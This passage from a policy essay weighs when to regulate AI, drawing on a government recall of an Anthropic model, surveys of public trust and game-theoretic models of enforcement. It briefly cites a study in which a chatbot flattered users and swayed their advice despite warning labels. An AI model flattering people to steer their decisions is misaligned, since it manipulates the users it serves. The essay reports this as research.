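The government also acted quickly only in emergencies. It took three days to recall a model, but getting outside auditors into the leading companies will have taken more than eight months from the Mythos announcement, even if every company meets the December deadline. A prior law could have put auditors and agreed tests in place by April, which is Winter and Bullock's argument for building capacity before it is needed.

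### What nobody can know yet

Nobody outside the government and Anthropic can tell whether the recall prevented any harm. An attack that never happens cannot be observed, and if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, a determined attacker could have used that model instead. But Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and a search of the data from the first three days might have shown whether anyone had used this jailbreak to prepare an attack. Independent experts could use those findings and the government's technical evidence to judge whether the danger justified the interruption.

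It is just as hard to say what an earlier law would have changed, because the answer depends on which law. California's disclosure rules were already in force and did not settle the dispute. A federal law with emergency powers might have changed the procedure more than the length of the suspension. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, even a preliminary suspension could have lasted longer than the 18 days Anthropic's models were under export controls. But Anthropic could have demanded a hearing, and a jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws might not have counted as an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had not, Fable 5 would have stayed online. Whether that would have been good depends on evidence the government has not released.

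## Do trust and predictability favour one order?

Almost everyone who argues about when to regulate AI promises AI that the public can trust and rules that firms can predict, including people who support opposite policies.

In 2020 the European Commission called trustworthiness a "prerequisite" for the uptake of AI, according to Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2023). When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, the Commission also offered firms legal certainty, and it now promises that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". South Korea's legislators included the creation of trust in the title of their AI law. In the United States, President Trump complained of a patchwork of 50 state regimes in his order of December 2025, and Londono thinks earlier digital technologies showed that such a patchwork is "self-defeating".

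Supporters of the EU's delay spoke of "simplification" and "burden reduction", as Raposo notes on Verfassungsblog. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* warned that the wider package, which also covered privacy law, would be "the greatest reversal of digital rights in a generation", at a time when the public wanted regulation more than ever.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Laux and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whose intentions are uncertain. A job applicant might trust a hiring tool, trust the regulator to catch a bad one, or trust neither. Philosophers distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is whether the tool or the regulator deserves to be trusted.

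The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to confusing trust with trustworthiness. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she said in a talk transcribed as *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* She wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else. Her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives examples of misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. A government therefore can't tell from a poll whether a rise in trust in AI is a good thing.

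*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, found that people who trusted the government to control AI tended to support slowing its development, while those who trusted AI companies or the technology itself tended not to. A government may therefore need some public trust before it can regulate AI. National governments start with an advantage, because people in a 25-country Pew poll generally trusted their own country most to regulate AI, as Combs (2025) reports in *AI anxiety*.

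Laux and colleagues criticise the EU for treating an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are "acceptable", and for leaving developers to make most of those judgements before they sell the system. Citizens may disagree about which risks are acceptable. The AI Act does require developers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after the sale, which answers part of the criticism. It also requires them to put the CE mark on these systems. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the mark as a shortcut that spares buyers from judging a system for themselves, though the shortcut is useful only if the assessment behind the mark is sound.

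### Do rules make AI safer?

The usual argument from trust is that rules make AI safer, people notice, they trust AI more, and so they use it more. If any of these steps fails, a government can regulate and still not get the adoption it hoped for.

Enforcement is the weak point in the first link. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled a game in which users decide whether to adopt AI, developers whether to pay for safety, and regulators whether to pay for enforcement. Members of each group gradually copy whichever behaviour pays best. Developers do better by complying when

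u × x × z > c

Here u is the penalty for unsafe AI, x is the share of users who adopt AI, z is the share of regulators who enforce the rules, and c is the extra cost of safety. In one of the paper's examples, u is 1.5 and c is 0.5, so x times z must exceed one third.

In the basic version of the game, regulators earn the same income whether or not they enforce the rules, so they save money by doing nothing. Enforcement then stops, and developers ignore the rules however large the penalty is on paper. Paying regulators a reward for each unsafe developer they catch can help, but it can also produce a cycle. Once developers comply, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they relax enforcement and unsafe products return.

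Alalawi and colleagues get better results when users adopt AI only if its regulator has a good record, because the regulator's income then depends on doing its job. If full adoption is worth 4 to regulators and enforcement costs 0.5, enforcement pays as long as more than an eighth of users adopt AI on this condition, even when every developer complies. If enforcement costs 5, it doesn't pay even when all users adopt on this condition. They think costs could well be high for frontier models, because testing them takes scarce experts and expensive computing.

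Their regulator is closer to a private auditor who earns more when products sell than to a public agency with a fixed budget. The users aren't much like job applicants either. The retailer chooses the hiring tool, and an applicant who distrusts it can avoid it only by not applying. People who might die in an engineered pandemic have no choice at all. Discerning users can therefore discipline chatbot makers more easily than they can prevent harm to either group.

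Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, treat trust as a habit of checking less often. In their game, AI becomes safe and popular only if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do occasionally. South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 would not meet the first condition, because a frontier developer would spend more than that on almost any serious precaution. The second condition is a reason to make developers document their models early, since documentation makes checking easier for the firms that build on those models.

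### Do people notice the rules?

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for the University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, they report that 83 percent knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic the figure was 95 percent, although the EU's AI Act had entered into force three months before the survey began.

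People's confidence in AI regulation seems to have little to do with how many rules there are. The share of Germans who thought AI regulation adequate fell from 41 percent in 2022 to 31 percent in 2024, the year the EU adopted the AI Act. None of the Act's duties had begun by then, so the drop does not show how well they work. Large majorities in India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt considered their safeguards sufficient, though none of those countries had an AI law as comprehensive as the EU's.

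Hearing about a law can also make people more wary. *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024) found that having heard of the AI Act affected whether people wanted to ban the technology, which includes recognising faces in a crowd, possibly because public discussion of the Act links it with risk and discrimination. People who follow such debates may also have been more worried already.

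Use regulation has an advantage at this step because it can require employers to tell applicants that software is ranking their CVs, whereas individuals get no such notice when a frontier model passes a hacking test.

### Does regulation raise trust?

People say regulation would increase their trust in AI. In Britain, 72 percent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2022/23, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) found national laws among the measures people considered most important for raising trust. In the global survey, 84 percent would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws or policies governed its responsible use, compared with 74 percent if an independent third party had vouched for it. This gap is awkward for legislators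 who rely on outside audits, though 74 percent is still a large majority.

These answers are people's guesses about how they would react. Gillespie and colleagues also found that people who thought regulation adequate were much more likely to trust AI, with a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. But one of their four questions about adequacy asked whether there were enough safeguards to make the respondent "feel comfortable" with AI. That is close to asking whether they trust it, so some of the correlation comes from the wording.

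Income may explain some of the rest. Among high earners, 69 percent thought existing regulation was sufficient, compared with 28 percent of low earners. High earners were also about twice as likely to trust AI and reported more benefits from it. People who benefit from AI may feel good about both the technology and the rules. Laux and colleagues report that earlier research on risk had the same problem, with evidence both that trust in institutions makes risks seem acceptable and that finding risks acceptable makes people trust institutions.

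Experiments can separate cause from effect, but those on trust in AI have mostly tested labels and descriptions, which are much weaker than laws. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of particular situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, even though it made no car safer. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which labels had no effect on trust, and another suggesting that labels help only when a system doesn't already seem trustworthy.

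Accurate information can lower trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which people trusted government more after reading about the benefits of AI in public services. Trust dropped sharply when they also read about risks, such as AI decisions that nobody could fully contest. A government that honestly explains why it needs frontier rules might see the same drop, and shouldn't treat it as a failure.

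### Does trust increase use?

AI use has grown without a matching rise in trust. Gillespie and colleagues compared 17 countries in late 2022 and late 2024. The share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34 to 71 percent, while trust fell in most of the countries and worry increased. Use might have grown faster if people had trusted AI more, but a lack of trust plainly did not slow it much, perhaps because the tools were useful and often free. Half of employees also feared being left behind if they didn't use AI.

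People may follow advice from a system they say they distrust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people who used a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

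### Is trust without safety a gain?

A rule could raise trust without making AI any safer, for instance by putting an official mark on products that nobody had properly tested. AI companies would gain, and some users might too. Alalawi and colleagues' model includes users who adopt unsafe AI because they are still better off with it than with no AI, as a careful student might be with an unreliable chatbot. The model does not include harm to anyone other than the users.

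For most people, though, misplaced trust is harmful. In the global survey, two-thirds of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. More trust would probably raise both figures. O'Neill thinks audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are "not worth having".

Staged regulation risks leading people to think that protections apply before they do. A job applicant in 2027 who has heard that the EU regulates AI may assume that a hiring tool already meets the Act's high-risk requirements, though those duties don't begin until December. This mistake is not yet common because so few people know of any AI law, but a successful publicity campaign for the Act could make it common.

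O'Neill also gives a reason not to expect much from disclosure alone. She says that over twenty or thirty years, institutions became subject to more and more reporting and inspection, while polls generally showed trust in them falling. She suspects that much of the published information was too complex for ordinary people to use. Developers' safety frameworks could easily have the same problem. But trust may also have fallen because more inspection uncovers more wrongdoing, in which case the public is right to trust less.

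### Three kinds of certainty

People who ask for predictable rules may want to know what a law requires, when it takes effect, or whether anyone will enforce it. A government can settle one of these questions without settling the others.

| Rules | Content | Starting date | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's audits of hiring tools | Clear | Known | Weak |
| EU duties for hiring tools | Most standards unfinished | Fixed, after one postponement | Many national authorities appointed late |
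| Colorado's 2024 act | Replaced before it applied | Postponed | None |
| US federal review of frontier models | Mostly undisclosed | In use since August 2026 | Voluntary, though officials have used export controls |

The EU postponed the duties for hiring tools by 16 months from August 2026. This favoured firms that had done nothing over those that had prepared on time and so spent money earlier than they needed to. Both kinds of firm may be slower to prepare next time.

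Citizens need predictability too, though lobbyists rarely mention this. Delaying a law gives employers time to plan, but job applicants then have to wait for a protection they had been promised.

### How firms respond

Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb ran an online experiment with more than a thousand US managers for *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?* (2022). They showed randomly chosen groups information about different AI regulations. Managers who saw this information gave more weight to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, but intended to adopt less AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethics, and less on training staff and buying software.

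This is a problem for the argument that rules build trust and so increase adoption. Rules might still reassure customers while making managers more hesitant. The experiment measured intentions rather than actual adoption, and it predates ChatGPT, which has since made AI much easier to adopt.

Gans cites a 2022 study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent when the law seemed likely to extend product liability. He takes this as a warning that even the prospect of regulation could delay AI. The companies that supplied materials for implants faced the threat of lawsuits, but innovation dropped among the companies that used those materials. Innovation in hiring tools could drop in a similar way if developers facing an unclear frontier law stopped supplying models to the companies that make them.

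Neither study isolates the effect of uncertainty. The managers read about regulation, and the implant industry faced a liability risk that was both larger and less certain than before. A researcher would have to compare a settled rule with an unsettled one of the same strictness to show that unpredictability itself causes harm. The fall in patents also doesn't show how many of the missing implants would have been dangerous.

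More recent evidence on AI suggests that many firms can tolerate unsettled rules. Between 2022 and 2024, workplace use grew most in Australia, Canada, the United States and Britain, according to Gillespie and colleagues. None of the four had a comprehensive national AI law, and Canada's bill was stuck in committee for much of that time. But these figures come from employees and mainly reflect cheap tools that a company can stop using at once. Predictability should matter more to a firm about to spend years building a medical device, because a new rule could make the investment worthless.

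The events of 2026 are the best available evidence of how unpredictable enforcement affects frontier developers. It interrupted sales of Anthropic's best models and delayed OpenAI's open launch, but neither company stopped developing new models.

### The patchwork argument

Advocates of a single national law argue that a company selling across the United States has to learn and follow every state's rules. The cost is hardest on small firms, which have fewer sales to spread it over. This is a reasonable argument for uniform rules, but it doesn't establish when Congress should adopt them.

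The argument is also stronger for uses than for frontier models. A retailer with shops in twenty states might face twenty definitions of an automated hiring decision, while a frontier developer is a large company dealing with a few very similar state laws. A developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents also meets California's usual one. Yet the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on catastrophic risk and left in place state laws on AI uses, where the patchwork is larger.

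Other reasons for that choice are that a frontier model is the same product in every state and raises questions of national security, while hiring is a local matter on which voters in Texas and New York may reasonably disagree. These reasons concern which level of government should decide, and they do little to show that differences between state frontier laws are costly.

The campaign for uniform AI rules has itself made regulation harder to predict. While the White House threatens state laws in court and Congress considers overriding them, a company can't be sure that a state law it is preparing for will survive.

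### The missing premise

Trust and predictability can each support any of the main positions on timing. Each argument needs a further premise, which advocates often don't state.

| Policy | Trust supports it if... | Predictability supports it if... |
|---|---|---|
| Early rules | people notice the rules and can tell whether they work | the first version will last |
| One comprehensive law | a scandal in one area makes people distrust all AI | legislators can settle both subjects at once |
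| A published staged timetable | people know which protections have begun | the government keeps to its dates |
| Delay | weak rules would damage trust more than having none | later rules will be better, and existing law is clear enough until then |

Few people notice AI rules, which weakens the argument that acting early builds trust. The argument that early rules provide predictability is stronger when the rules are narrow. A duty to register a model is likely to survive in some form, whereas Colorado replaced its broad AI law before it took effect.

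It is plausible but unproven that a scandal over one use of AI would reduce trust in other uses, which would favour one comprehensive law. People distinguish between uses. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* found that they approved less of AI in managing staff than in other areas. They might therefore respond to a biased hiring tool by distrusting hiring tools but continue to use chatbots. An AI-enabled catastrophe could reduce trust in AI more widely because of its scale.

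A staged timetable depends on dates that politicians can easily change, as they did in the EU and Colorado. Koh and Sanguanmoo wanted a speed limit that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. A timetable should also give politicians no reason to abandon it, which is more likely if the government funds the standards and the enforcement staff before it announces the date.

Delay needs the most justification, because its advocates have to show that waiting will lead to a better rule and that companies and citizens can rely on existing law in the meantime. Existing law may be clear enough on discrimination in hiring, but it gave Anthropic little basis for predicting how the government would use export controls in June 2026.
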